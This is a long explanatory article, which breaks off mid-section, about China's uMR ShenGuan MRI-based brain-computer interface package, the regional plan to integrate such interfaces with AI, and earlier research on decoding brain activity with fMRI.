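# uMR ShenGuan: China's MRI-based brain-computer interface system and the push to join such interfaces with AI

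## The two announcements of August 2026 and the basic ideas behind them

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity, decodes it in real time and uses the result to drive a device or give feedback. On 23 August 2026, at a conference in Tianjin, Tianjin University and the scanner maker United Imaging Healthcare released uMR ShenGuan, a package of scanners, hardware adaptations, tools and software for using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in work on BCIs. Yu called it the world's first "full-stack" solution for MRI-based BCIs in *China's First MRI-Based Brain-Computer Interface Conference Held in Tianjin*, published on the university's website.

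Three days later, on 26 August, Chinese media reported that the market regulators of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei had issued a joint work plan for the region's BCI industry. The plan aims to speed up the integration of BCIs with artificial intelligence and widen their uses, according to *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI* (Li, 2026). The day of issue is unclear because *《京津冀脑机接口跨区域质量强链工作方案》印发* (第一财经, 2026), a short business-news item, gives the date only as "recently".

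The two announcements were separate. A company and a university launched the product, while three government agencies that deal with product quality and standards wrote the plan. Li's article on the plan mentions neither uMR ShenGuan nor MRI. *京津冀联合部署脑机接口质量强链 明确五项重点任务*, a China News Service report that 蔡 (2026) edited for a state portal, doesn't mention them either, and the hardware it describes consists of electrodes and chips. Another agency, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approves medical devices, and the coverage of the product's release mentions no NMPA approval for the package. The two events are linked mainly by Tianjin and one scientist, Ming Dong. He praised the product to the newspaper Global Times on 24 August, in *China releases 1st full-stack MRI-based BCI solution in the world* (Li, 2026), and talked to the same reporter about the plan two days later.

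### The organisations involved

United Imaging Healthcare is a Shanghai company that makes medical scanners, and "uMR" is the name of its MRI line. By the end of 2020 it had sold more than 1,300 MRI products and held the largest share of the Chinese market, according to the *CAS Science and Technology Promotion and Development Prize 2021*, a Chinese Academy of Sciences brochure that honours a research team working with the company. *China's First MRI-BCI Summit Launches uMR ShenGuan Solution and Industry Alliance*, from the trade site G-MedTech, lists the company's earlier brain research projects, including an operating room for BCI surgery with Tongji Hospital and a scanner platform for studying disorders of consciousness with Hangzhou Normal University.

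Tianjin University takes part in the work through the Haihe Laboratory of Brain-Computer Interaction and Human-Machine Integration, directed by Ming Dong, a vice president of the university. *Tianjin boosts status as BCI powerhouse* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory has produced several start-ups and that Tianjin has opened an industrial cluster meant to bring non-invasive BCIs, which need no surgery, to market. Ming told the China Education News journalist 陈 (2026), in *全国首届磁共振脑机接口大会在天津举行*, that the partners have complementary strengths because the university knows how to do BCI research from end to end and the company owns high-end scanner technology.

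The two had been working together for at least ten months. On 18 October 2025 they opened the ShenGong-ShenGuan platform, a custom MRI research installation at the Haihe Laboratory, together with Peking University, Tsinghua University and several hospitals, according to Tianjin University (2026). Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, called it the world's first MRI platform customised for BCI technology. The product that grew out of the work there was also described as a world first, less than a year later.

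At the August conference, which drew nearly 400 people, they also founded an alliance for MRI-based BCIs. According to G-MedTech, its members include universities, large hospitals such as Xuanwu and Tiantan in Beijing, two device companies and several centres that test medical devices. Some of the bodies that may one day examine products of this kind therefore belong to the same alliance as the companies that make them. The alliance plans joint studies across hospitals and work on standards. On 27 October 2026, United Imaging also signed a partnership on imaging for BCIs with the Walk Again Project, a foreign organisation that works on BCIs and the rehabilitation of patients with neurological damage, according to 东方财富网's *联影医疗与Walk Again Project达成战略合作*.

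### How a brain-computer interface works

*BCI technology gathers pace in China, creating new health, well-being possibilities* (闫, 2026) describes a woman being treated at a hospital in Tianjin after a stroke. She wore a cap full of sensors and had electrodes on her forearm. On a screen in front of her, a virtual hand slowly closed while she concentrated on making a fist. The electrodes fired, and her fingers curled. The company that built her device is an offshoot of the Haihe Laboratory.

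The cap first *acquires* a signal by recording electrical activity from the scalp, and software then *decodes* it. Therapies of this type rely on motor imagery, or imagining a movement, because the brain keeps producing signals related to movement even when the body no longer responds. Imagining a hand movement usually weakens certain brain rhythms, of roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second, over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head, and the software can detect that drop. It recovers very little of what the patient is thinking, since it only picks among a few prepared options, such as "fist" or "rest".

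Once the decoder outputs "fist", the system must *act*, in this case by stimulating the forearm muscles. The last step is to *feed back* the result. The patient sees and feels her hand close just after she tried to close it, and then she tries again. The hope is that many repetitions will rebuild the connection between brain and hand. Gu Bin, who runs the company that makes the device, told Xinhua that this training is more intensive and efficient than having a therapist move the patient's limbs. However, he has a commercial interest in the device, and the article gives no trial figures to support his claim.

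China's medical regulator, the NMPA, included much the same sequence in its June 2026 definition of BCI medical devices. It defined them as equipment that measures neural signals from the central nervous system, by invasive or non-invasive means, and decodes them in real time so that the patient and an external device can interact or form a closed loop. *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026) reports that the purpose must be to improve, restore or replace some function of the central nervous system. An ordinary brain scan falls outside this definition because a radiologist reads the images later and the patient receives no feedback while the scanner runs.

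In everyday use, the term BCI is applied more loosely. The Haihe Laboratory has been testing children with cochlear implants, electronic devices that restore some hearing. Doctors can tell whether a child hears a sound, but a small child often cannot explain whether it was clear or made sense. The laboratory tries to determine this from brainwave patterns, and 闫 counted the test as BCI technology. The test acquires and decodes a signal, but the account mentions no device that the signal controls. This looser usage matters for a product with "MRI-based BCI" in its name, because a scanner can help BCI research in several ways without being part of a loop.

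### From the scalp to the inside of the brain

BCIs also differ in how close their sensors come to the neurons. A non-invasive interface, like the stroke patient's cap, stays outside the head. For a semi-invasive one, a surgeon places electrodes beneath the skull but leaves the brain tissue intact. An invasive interface has electrodes that enter the tissue, though some writers call any interface that requires surgery invasive.

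Bone and skin weaken and blur the brain's electrical signals, so sensors under the skull record a stronger and more local signal, but implanting them requires surgery that carries risks of bleeding and infection. Current Chinese plans include all three kinds. An official call for examples of BCI use in Jiangsu province, *关于征集2026年度脑机接口产业典型应用场景的通知*, lists them together for treating epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and depression.

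Implants in China have moved beyond research. A patient in Anhui province received the province's first semi-invasive BCI in April 2026 and was in rehabilitation training by July. In March, as Li reported in the article on the regulators' plan, China approved what the Global Times called the world's first invasive BCI medical device to reach the market, and the national health insurance administration gave it an insurance code the same month. *Hongqiao brain-computer interface cluster unveils new innovations* (2026), from Shanghai Hongqiao International Central Business District, reports that Shanghai's first approved implantable BCI device has since entered clinical use. This matters for uMR ShenGuan because MRI scans require special care for patients with metal and electronics in their heads, and the number of such patients is growing.

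MRI is non-invasive. It needs no surgery or electrodes, and it can image the deepest parts of the brain. But the patient has to lie inside a large magnet, so patients won't be able to use MRI at home the way they might one day use an EEG cap.

### What EEG, MRI and functional MRI measure

The stroke patient's cap records an electroencephalogram, or EEG. When many thousands of neurons in a patch of the brain's surface are active together, their small currents add up to a voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect. This voltage is typically only tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). Reporting on the 2025 platform, Xinhua said that scalp signals contain a great deal of information but are very weak, and described this as a persistent problem in the field.

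EEG is good at showing when brain activity happens. The electric field reaches the scalp with practically no delay, so an amplifier that takes a thousand readings a second can track the activity from one millisecond to the next. EEG is much worse at showing where the activity arose, because the skull blurs the field and different arrangements of active spots inside the head can produce the same pattern on the scalp. Any location calculated from EEG alone therefore depends on assumptions about the head and the sources in it.

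MRI starts from something quite different, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, most of them in the body's water. In a strong magnetic field these nuclei wobble like spinning tops, at a frequency that depends on the strength of the field:

f = 42.58 MHz × B

Here B is the field strength in tesla (T). At 3 T, a common strength in hospitals, the frequency is about 128 MHz; at 9.4 T it is about 400 MHz. A radio pulse at the right frequency tips the nuclei, and as they recover they give off a faint radio signal. The signal's strength and how fast it fades depend on the tissue, so grey matter, white matter and fluid look different in the image.

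The formula also explains how MRI locates signals within the head. The scanner adds a gradient, a magnetic field that grows steadily from one side to the other, so that nuclei in different places wobble at slightly different frequencies. With a gradient of 40 millitesla per metre, the frequencies at two points one millimetre apart differ by about 1,700 cycles per second. The scanner switches gradients in different directions, and a computer sorts the returning signal by frequency and phase to work out where each part came from and build an image. EEG has no equivalent way of encoding position in its signal.

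A plain MRI image shows the brain's structure, which barely changes from one thought to the next. To follow activity, researchers use functional MRI (fMRI), which in its usual form tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a region work harder, the vessels around them bring in more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons use up. Haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen disturbs the magnetic field slightly, while oxygen-carrying haemoglobin hardly does, so the extra supply makes the region's MRI signal a little stronger. The measurement is indirect, and the blood response trails the neurons by several seconds, as the financial journalist 郑 (2026) pointed out in *脑机接口扩圈，磁共振被拉进来了*, an article on the Tianjin release.

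Suppose the stroke patient imagined making a fist inside a scanner while wearing an EEG cap designed for use there. The cap would detect a change in her brain rhythms within a fraction of a second but locate it only roughly. The fMRI images could locate the activity to within a few millimetres, but only after the attempt was over. A doctor who wants to know which part of the damaged motor area has started to work again may well care more about location than speed. A device that has to close her hand at the moment she means to close it cannot rely on fMRI, because the blood response that fMRI measures comes too late.

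A stronger magnet can show finer spatial detail, but it does not make the blood respond sooner. *超高场磁共振成像的现状和展望* (覃 and 高, 2025) reviewed scanners of 7 T and above, which physicists call ultra-high-field, and listed a better signal-to-noise ratio and finer spatial detail among their advantages. Such machines can separate layers and small columns of cells within the brain's surface, which helps researchers work out which way information flows. The makers of uMR ShenGuan name three field strengths for it (3.0 T, 5.0 T and 9.4 T), and only 9.4 T is ultra-high by this definition.

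This difference between timing and place is the main scientific reason for combining the two methods, and the Tianjin partners appear to have it in mind. Fan Qiuyun, a vice dean at Tianjin University's medical school, told Zheng that a volunteer can lie in the scanner wearing a device that records signals and perform a task while both instruments collect data. According to the official description, uMR ShenGuan can capture neural activity at the millisecond scale and measure brain structure at a scale finer than a millimetre. Yu does not specify which instrument provides the millisecond timing, though EEG is the obvious candidate.

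### Where the information comes from

Nearly all public information about uMR ShenGuan originates with its makers. Yu's account on the university website shares most of its sentences with PR Newswire's *China's 1st Full-stack MRI-Based BCI Solution Released in Tianjin* (2026), a press release that Tianjin University issued on 27 August. The press release describes the system as "China's 1st" in the headline but as "the world's first" in the text.

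Chinese newspapers covered the release widely, but the reports add less than their number suggests. *全球首个磁共振脑机接口全栈式解决方案正式发布* (陈, 2026) in China Science Daily, *联影医疗与天津大学联合发布磁共振脑机接口全栈式解决方案* in 证券时报 and the China Education News report describe the product in almost the same words, so they probably drew on a common handout. In China Science Daily, Wang Zhenchang, a professor at Beijing Friendship Hospital, says that an MRI-based BCI is more than an MRI machine and a BCI device put side by side. The Global Times attributes nearly the same remark to an unnamed spokesperson for the research team.

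Much of this press is state-run. Xinhua is the government's news agency, and the Securities Times, the third of the papers with the shared description, operates under the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, as does the Global Times. All the accounts agree on the conference's date and hosts, and state control is no reason to doubt such details. Claims such as "world's first" are less certain, since none of these papers tried to check them. There has been little foreign coverage. Electronics For You's *MRI System Creates Closed-Loop BCI*, from the Indian trade press, at least attributes the claim to the makers, but it seems to be a reworking of the Global Times article, with the same photograph.

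The closest thing to independent reporting is 郑's article, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn on 26 August. 郑 conducted interviews and reported qualifications that the official texts omit. How BCIs and MRI should work together is still being explored, and adapting the package to some of United Imaging's 3 T and 5 T scanners is still only planned, although the university's text lists both field strengths as supported. But 郑 quoted only Fan and United Imaging's Yuan Jianmin, who both work for the partners. Like the rest of the coverage, the article gives no test results or patient numbers.

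## What uMR ShenGuan contains and what "full-stack" means

Yuan Jianmin, who directs joint innovation in United Imaging's MRI business, told China Science Daily that uMR ShenGuan is "not an isolated product". He said the company wants MRI, until now a diagnostic instrument, to sense the brain and supply the feedback in a brain-computer loop. In his view, success depends on the whole process working, from basic research through to the clinic, rather than on any single technical figure. The name uMR ShenGuan therefore covers several parts rather than one machine, and the list of those parts is the best guide to what a hospital or laboratory would get.

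### The announced parts

The base consists of MRI scanners that United Imaging was already making before the August release. In May 2021 United Imaging (2021) introduced the uMR Jupiter, a 5 T whole-body scanner for humans, and the uMR 9.4T, which it developed with a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Wuhan for animal research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the 5 T machine by May 2024, according to United Imaging (2024). United Imaging (联影医疗 2025) told investors that hospitals and institutes in China had installed more than 40 of them by the middle of 2025. Its Chinese revenue from scanners of 5 T and above grew by more than 50% in the first half of 2026, according to 证券时报's *联影医疗：上半年国内5T及以上磁共振产品收入同比增超50%*.

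Doctors can use 3 T and 5 T machines on patients. The uMR 9.4T is used on animals because its opening is only 30 centimetres wide, according to Fudan University's *Core Facilities*. The launch reports give no model names, but if the package's 9.4 T scanner is this one, the promised path from basic research to the clinic partly means moving from animals to people. China has a 9.4 T magnet big enough for a whole person, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Homegrown Superconducting Magnets Make World-class MRI Scans Affordable* (2026) credits to the Academy's Institute of Electrical Engineering. No launch report connects that magnet with uMR ShenGuan.

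A scanner's usefulness for brain research depends on its gradients as well as its field strength. Stronger gradients help with fast imaging and with tracing the brain's wiring, and they vary widely among United Imaging's 3 T models. The uMR Ultra reaches 100 mT/m, according to *United Imaging Broadens Imaging Portfolio and Advances Native AI at RSNA 2025*, while the uMR Sagitta, which the company showed in 2024 and had not submitted to the FDA, exceeds 240 mT/m. A hospital with an ordinary 3 T scanner may therefore not get the performance described in the launch texts, even after the planned adaptation to its model is finished.

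The *hardware adaptation* deals with the scanner's main magnetic field, which has to be almost perfectly even. Metal or electronics near the head disturb the field, making parts of the image shift, smear or vanish. Engineers correct the unevenness by shimming, which usually means running currents through extra coils. Unevenness is fairly easy to correct when the field strength changes steadily from one side of the head to the other. The makers say uMR ShenGuan also compensates for "high-order" unevenness, which varies across the head in a more complicated way, as it does around a device.

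A scanner and a BCI device also interfere with each other electrically, and the makers offer the *MRI-compatible BCI toolkit* to address this. The scanner's pulses can swamp the tiny voltages that an EEG cap records, and the cap's electronics can add noise to the images. The makers haven't published the toolkit's contents, so it could consist of hardware (caps, leads and filters), software, or both. It is also unclear how one toolkit would serve all three field strengths, because the frequency of the radio pulses rises with the field, and a cap found safe at 3 T needs testing again at 5 T and 9.4 T.

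*MRI-guided neuromodulation* is the "writing" part of the package, which China Science Daily vaguely calls a "new paradigm". It includes two pieces of software. One analyses the deep nuclei, clusters of neurons beneath the brain's outer layer, some of which are targets for treatment. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons often place a stimulating electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, which is only several millimetres across and hard to make out on many scans. The software presumably outlines such structures automatically. The other is a planning system whose Chinese name refers to planning before an operation. It would help a surgeon choose the target and a safe path to it. The makers say the package also covers navigation during treatment and adjustments afterwards. The list doesn't include a stimulator, so a hospital would apparently have to supply its own or buy one separately.

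It is unclear from the launch reports whether the *collaboration platform* is meant for people or instruments. The Chinese word in its name, 协同, can describe people or institutions working together or instruments acting in step. A platform for people could be little more than a shared workspace, but one for instruments would need to give the scanner, the EEG amplifier and the stimulator a common clock, which is essential for any closed loop. The reports also list a "uMR online ecosystem", which may be related to AppCenter, a service for sharing applications and collaborating through the cloud that United Imaging promoted in May 2026.

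The last part, the *uAIFI AI platform*, is much older than the project. In 2021 the name covered a method of speeding up scans, software that reconstructs cleaner images, a contactless sensor for a patient's vital signs and a more flexible receiver coil. AuntMinnieEurope's *United Imaging showcases AI backbone at ECR 2025* gives the company's figure of 88 seconds for a head scan with this acceleration. China Science Daily now lists uAIFI as a "brain-inspired AI platform", but the company's releases of 2021 and 2024 don't describe decoding brain activity. Faster scans and cleaner images would help a BCI, but working out what a person is trying to do requires different software, which the company may have added to uAIFI without publishing details.

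### From a Tianjin laboratory to a product

The package grew out of the ShenGong-ShenGuan platform. The name "ShenGong" comes from the university, whose neural engineering team built a robot called ShenGong in 2014 that let disabled people grasp objects by controlling a mechanical arm through EEG. According to 环球网, the team has since used the name for a family of projects, including a way to measure pressure inside the skull without opening it and a method for tuning cochlear implants. The commercial package keeps "ShenGuan" but replaces "ShenGong" with the company's prefix, uMR.

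The Binhai high-tech zone and a state laboratory for medical materials and devices joined the universities and hospitals behind the platform's launch in October 2025, according to Tianjin University's *2025 Brain-Computer Interface (BCI)-Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Summit & Global Launch Ceremony* (2026). Zhang Qiang, United Imaging's chairman, is also deputy director of that laboratory, so the partners were not all independent of one another. The Ministry of Science and Technology supported the work through its National Key Research and Development Program, but the university doesn't give the size of the grant.

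According to the makers, this installation could already do much of what they promised for the package the following August. Xinhua's *China launches new magnetic resonance platform to support BCI technology* (2025) describes EEG recording during a scan, and ultrasonic and electrical stimulation linked to the imaging in real time. Xinhua gave the timing as "sub-second", while the 2026 launch texts give it as "millisecond-level". The platform's scanner was less new than the word "customised" suggests. Its peak gradient of 650 mT/m equalled that of the uMR NX Frontier, a research brain scanner that United Imaging had presented in May 2024, and it was probably based in large part on that machine.

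郑 reported that over the following months the partners worked to make BCI components compatible with magnets, adapt the scanner to those components, merge the two kinds of data and move from animal research towards human patients. They were trying to turn abilities they had tested on research equipment into a toolkit and a package that others could use.

Fan Qiuyun, the platform's chief scientist, said that AI tools for assisting with medical images had entered the application process for class III devices and would soon reach clinics (龚, 2025, *全球首套脑机交互定制化磁共振平台在天津启用*). Class III is China's highest-risk category and gets the strictest review. The claim applied to AI tools from the project, not to the scanner or the platform as a whole, and an application can fail. The launch reports of August 2026 mention no decision on it. They also don't make clear whether any of those tools went into uMR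 ShenGuan, although the software for deep nuclei would be a natural candidate.

### What "full-stack" covers

Programmers use "full-stack" for work on every layer of an application, from the user interface to the database. The Tianjin partners apply the word to four stages of working with the brain: acquisition, decoding, modulation and evaluation. Acquisition and decoding are the first steps of any BCI, though here acquisition also includes imaging the brain's structure. Modulation stimulates the brain to change its activity, and evaluation checks whether the change occurred and whether it helped. China Science Daily summarizes the sequence as reading the brain, writing to it and verifying the result.

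The announced parts cover these stages unevenly. The scanners, the shimming and the toolkit serve acquisition. For modulation, there is software to plan and guide the treatment, but no announced device to deliver it. Evaluation probably means scanning the patient again, which a hospital with a suitable scanner can already do. Decoding is covered least, even though it is the stage that makes a system a BCI. No announced part has decoding as its stated purpose. It may be included in uAIFI or the collaboration platform, and 龚's article on the 2025 installation refers to high-precision decoding, so the partners probably have some software for it, but they haven't described any as part of this product.

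The texts also differ on how far along the work is. Yu wrote that the solution "spans the entire process". According to the Securities Times, the release and the founding of the alliance are intended to connect the chain from acquisition to evaluation, which allows for the possibility that some links don't work yet. This more cautious wording fits better with the exploratory stage that 郑 described.

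"Full-stack" in the product's name refers to the four stages, but United Imaging also aims to control its supply chain. At the launch, its representative Xue Min spoke of keeping the "full chain" under the company's own control, including complete machines, core parts and the components inside them. *校企共同发起成立磁共振脑机接口创新联盟*, a second report from the conference, published in China Science Daily, quotes him on giving China more initiative in international competition over BCIs. Controlling the supply chain does not guarantee a good decoder, and a company could have a good decoder without that control.

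uMR ShenGuan is a package, which makes it harder to judge than a single device or a research installation. A single device, such as the uMR Jupiter, has a model number and a specification sheet, so a buyer can compare it with a rival. The ShenGong-ShenGuan platform is a research installation in one laboratory, where its builders can adjust everything by hand and no one else depends on it. uMR ShenGuan is supposed to bring that work to other sites, which is harder because the staff there won't have built the equipment.

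uMR ShenGuan is also a long way from being an approved treatment. By contrast, the NMPA has registered NEO, an implant from the Chinese company 博睿康, for the specific purpose of making up for lost hand movement, and Shanghai has included it in medical insurance, according to the Economic Information Daily's *脑机接口应用加速推广 投资迎来爆发式增长* (2026). In the same article, Ye Kangli, an executive at a rival company, explains that makers of invasive and semi-invasive BCIs have to finish clinical trials and obtain a national registration before they can mass-produce and sell their products. The NMPA's guidance of June 2026 puts every invasive or implanted BCI in class III. It is unclear how the NMPA would classify a package of scanners, accessories and planning software, and the class might well differ from part to part. The FDA's clearance of the 5 T scanner doesn't help here, since it covers the scanner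 as an imaging machine.

### Whether it is the world's first

The makers claim to have released the world's first full-stack solution for MRI-based BCIs. For that to be true, the package must cover the full stack, and it is doubtful that it covers decoding. "MRI-based BCI" must also have a definite meaning, but the launch texts use the term loosely enough to include a scan that guides a surgeon. Finally, no one else can have already offered the same combination. The makers also defined the category themselves, and almost any product would be first in a narrow enough category.

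Most of the individual abilities are old. Researchers began recording EEG inside MRI scanners in the 1990s. Real-time fMRI, in which software analyses each image soon after the scanner takes it, dates from the same decade, as do the first experiments with magnetic brain stimulation during a scan. The equipment is no longer unusual either. Fudan University's *MRI Compatible EEG System* lists one among the university's instruments, along with a mock scanner and a projector for showing pictures to volunteers during fMRI.

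Other groups are also working on the harder parts. Huang, He and Chen (2025), in *Hybrid Pneumatic-Hydraulic Actuation System for High-Precision MRI-Guided Robotic Stereotactic Neurointervention*, presented a robot for brain procedures such as placing electrodes. MRI during the operation lets the surgeon respond to tissue shifts that a scan from the day before can't show. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *High-resolution and high-fidelity MRI* describes imaging methods that reduce the distortion around implants, the same problem the Tianjin package addresses with shimming. In October 2025, Tongji University's *Prof. Zhanshan Wang and Prof. Xinbin Cheng's team member Prof. Zhenyue Chen* (2025) announced a platform from a team in Shanghai and Zurich that combines optical imaging with MRI. It tracks neurons, their supporting cells and the blood response at once in real time, which Tongji also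 calls a first.

BCI companies already use MRI without a dedicated package. Neuralink, the American maker of brain implants, runs a Siemens scanner at its imaging site in Texas for detailed anatomical images and fMRI, according to a job advertisement that 郑 found.

This may well still be the first time a scanner maker has sold imaging, shimming, a BCI toolkit and stimulation planning under one name and promised that they work together. Such a package would be useful because laboratories that combine EEG and fMRI often assemble the equipment from several suppliers and then spend months finding out why the signals are noisy. Confirming even this narrower claim would require comparing the package with what Siemens, GE and Philips sell to research hospitals, which none of the launch coverage does. The "China's 1st" in the headline of the PR Newswire release is a safer claim, since it would remain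 true even if one of those foreign companies had sold such a package earlier.

### The innovation alliance

At the same conference, the partners founded an alliance to bring the package to other hospitals. China Science Daily's report lists Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities as members, along with two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one in Shenzhen and one in Wuhan. The Wuhan institute succeeded the one that helped develop the 9.4 T animal scanner. The hospitals listed are the two Beijing hospitals, West China in Chengdu, and Huanhu in Tianjin, which was also a partner in the 2025 platform. The device companies are Xiangyu Medical and Kunmai Medical. All the members named in the report are Chinese, and United Imaging is the only scanner maker among them.

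According to Fan, the alliance will train specialists and organise academic exchange, as well as run joint studies and work on standards. The studies matter most for the product because results from several hospitals would show whether it works outside the laboratory where it began. The reports give no protocol, start date or number of patients for the studies.

Public descriptions of the membership differ on whether it includes regulatory bodies. China Science Daily counts the device-testing centres as supervisory bodies, and Yu's article for the university lists "regulatory science institutes" among the members. The university's later press release replaces that phrase with "related companies and institutions". The reason for the change is unknown. The testing centres' involvement makes sense, since someone has to work out how to test a BCI device inside a running scanner. They would be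 better placed to judge the results if they published rules for taking part and for stepping aside when a member's product comes up for testing.

### What the makers have not disclosed

The launch reports mention no price, customer or medical device registration for uMR ShenGuan. They don't make clear whether a hospital that already owns a uMR scanner could buy the toolkit and software as an upgrade. No scientific paper on the complete system seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Yu wrote that since October 2025 the partners had done "research and technical validation" in four areas: recording brain activity, guiding stimulation, improving the scanner hardware and making BCI equipment compatible with MRI. She gave no results for any of the four.

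United Imaging routinely publishes gradient strengths, scan times and coil counts for its scanners, so the lack of figures for uMR ShenGuan is unusual. A few simple measurements would tell a buyer a lot: image quality with and without an EEG cap at each field strength, EEG quality with the scanner running and idle, and the delay between a change in the brain and the system's response. The company could also state how many people it tested to measure that delay.

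## Four ways an MRI scanner can be part of a brain-computer interface

The phrase "MRI-based BCI" can cover at least four jobs for the scanner, which differ in when the scan takes place and in who, or what, uses the images. The delay between a change in the brain and the system's response matters a great deal if the scanner itself has to detect what a patient is trying to do, but hardly at all if a surgeon looks at the images a week later.

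In *live decoding*, the scanner is the interface. Software analyses the images while the patient is still in the scanner, and the result moves a cursor, picks a letter or changes what the patient sees on a screen. In *decoder training*, the scanner records alongside an EEG cap or an implant, and engineers use the images to improve a decoder that later runs without the scanner. *Targeting* means mapping the brain so that a surgeon knows where to place electrodes or a clinician where to aim stimulation. *Outcome measurement* means scanning a patient again after treatment to see what changed.

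A scanner could in principle be used in all four ways with the stroke patient in Tianjin who practised closing her hand with an EEG cap. Live decoding, the only one that would let her control anything through the scanner, could detect that she was imagining a fist and trigger the electrodes on her forearm, though several seconds late. Scans made while she wore a cap could help engineers find the mix of scalp signals that best reflects activity in her brain's hand area. If she later wanted an implant, a map of her surviving motor cortex would help the surgeon. A scan after three months of training might show new activity around the damaged tissue.

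### Where the announced functions of uMR ShenGuan fit

China Science Daily printed the fullest list of the system's functions. The makers haven't grouped them by role, and the descriptions are short, so the grouping below is partly guesswork.

| Announced function | Most likely job | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing neural activity at the millisecond scale | Decoder training | Probably means EEG during the scan |
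| Measuring brain structure below a millimetre | Targeting, outcome measurement | Structure changes too slowly to carry commands |
| Correcting uneven magnetic fields | Decoder training, outcome measurement | Keeps images usable when a device is in place |
| MRI-compatible BCI toolkit | Decoder training | Lets a BCI device and the scanner record together |
| Analysis of deep nuclei | Targeting | Finds structures that surgeons stimulate |
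| Planning system for neuromodulation | Targeting | Helps the surgeon before the operation |
| Real-time navigation during treatment | Targeting | Images guide the clinician |
| Optimisation after treatment | Outcome measurement | Results so far inform the next round of treatment |
| Collaboration platform, uAIFI, online ecosystem | Unclear | Public descriptions are too vague |

None of the listed functions is mainly for live decoding, though the toolkit could support it. Yet the makers' language, especially the phrase "core perception and feedback hub" in Li's article on the release, suggests live decoding more strongly than any other use.

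### Live decoding, from a maze to photographs

Researchers have decoded brain activity live with MRI for more than twenty years, mostly with a handful of healthy volunteers. Yoo, Fairneny and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface using fMRI*, had volunteers in a 3 T scanner steer through a simple maze by performing a different mental task for each direction. They subtracted silently to go up, spoke silently to go down, and imagined clenching the right or left hand to go right or left. The four tasks activate clearly different brain regions, so coarse images were enough to tell them apart.

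A conference abstract by Yoo and colleagues gives the procedure for two healthy men. The researchers first recorded a template for each task, a map of the regions that became active. In the maze, each man chose a direction and performed the matching task in three 15-second blocks, with rests in between. Software then compared the new map with each template using the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap:

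D = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of active points in the new scan, B is the set in the template, and |A ∩ B| is the number of points they share. D is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and the software selected the move whose template gave the highest D. One man finished in the minimum of 12 moves. The other took 13 because the software once decoded left as right, which gave an accuracy of 92.3%. Each move needed a scan of almost two minutes, so even the 12-move run took more than 20 minutes.

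Six years later, *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti and colleagues, 2010) reported that a patient had used mental tasks to answer questions. The team scanned 54 people with severe brain injuries and asked them to imagine playing tennis or moving around a familiar place. Five could change their brain activity on request. The team asked one of the five, a man diagnosed as vegetative (awake at times but apparently unaware), six yes-or-no questions about his life, including one about his father's name. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the familiar place for the other. His brain activity matched the right answer to five questions, but there was almost no activity to interpret on the sixth.

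*Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010), an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, repeated Nachev and Husain's objection to earlier work of this kind, that activity in a brain region isn't enough to prove the behaviour that usually goes with it. The word "tennis" might set off activity in motor areas without any decision by the listener. The objection is weaker against the yes-or-no experiment, because the cue to respond was the same neutral word whichever answer was right. If the man's brain activity had nothing to do with the questions, the chance of five right answers out of five would be one in 32. Still, he was one patient out of 54, and the team appears to have worked out his answers from recorded images rather than during the scan.

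Sorger and colleagues (2012) moved from yes-or-no answers to the whole alphabet, decoding the letters in real time. Scientific American's *New Brain-Machine Spelling Device Could Help the Paralyzed Communicate* describes how six healthy adults looked at a table of 26 letters and a blank, arranged in three rows of nine. Each row had its own task: motor imagery, mental arithmetic or silent recitation. A character's position in the row determined when the task started and how long it lasted. Arithmetic that began after 20 seconds meant O if it lasted 10 seconds and Q if it lasted 30. Three tasks and nine timings give 27 combinations. The blood response is slow and blurs the timing, but differences of ten seconds are large enough to detect.

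The volunteers, most of whom had trained for just an hour, needed about 50 seconds per letter. The software got 82% of letters right, compared with about 4% expected from guessing. Asked about a recent holiday, one volunteer spelled "INDCNERCA". The researchers recognised this as Indonesia and asked what the person had liked most there. They could ask this follow-up question only because the software had decoded the answer during the session.

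A stronger magnet has not made this kind of spelling faster. *Magnetic resonance imaging at 9.4 T* (Ivanov, De Martino and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of an improved version with eight healthy people in a 9.4 T scanner at Maastricht University. A six-letter word took 11 minutes. The team reported that it decoded every word correctly, but its average score of 10.4 seems less impressive. The score adds up the rank of each correct letter among the software's guesses, so a word gets 6 if every correct letter is the first guess and 12 if every one is the second. The correct letter's average rank was therefore about 1.7, closer to second than first. The team did the systematic analysis after the scans and tried live decoding only informally with a few people.

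Others changed the feedback. *Controlling an avatar by thought using real-time fMRI* linked the scanner to virtual reality to explore whether volunteers could perform a BCI task there despite the delay. The biggest recent change is in the decoder. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to reconstruct photographs that a man was looking at in a 3 T scanner. The software waited about eight seconds for the blood response to build up and produced a picture resembling the photograph roughly 15 seconds after the man first saw it. When the software instead had to pick the photograph from 50 candidates, it was right 36% of the time at its fastest setting and 58% when it waited about half a minute, compared with 2% for guessing.

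The man was one of the researchers. The team did run the system live, but these figures come from replaying recorded data as if it were arriving live. The software recovered what he saw, not what he wanted to do. Iyer and colleagues suggest using it for feedback rather than commands, for example by showing patients with depression how their perception of a picture exaggerates its negative features.

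### Using the scanner to improve an EEG decoder

The slow blood response matters less if engineers use the scanner only while building the decoder. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *FRIST*, tried this with individual fingers. Fingers are hard to tell apart with EEG because their brain areas lie next to each other, but fMRI can separate them much better.

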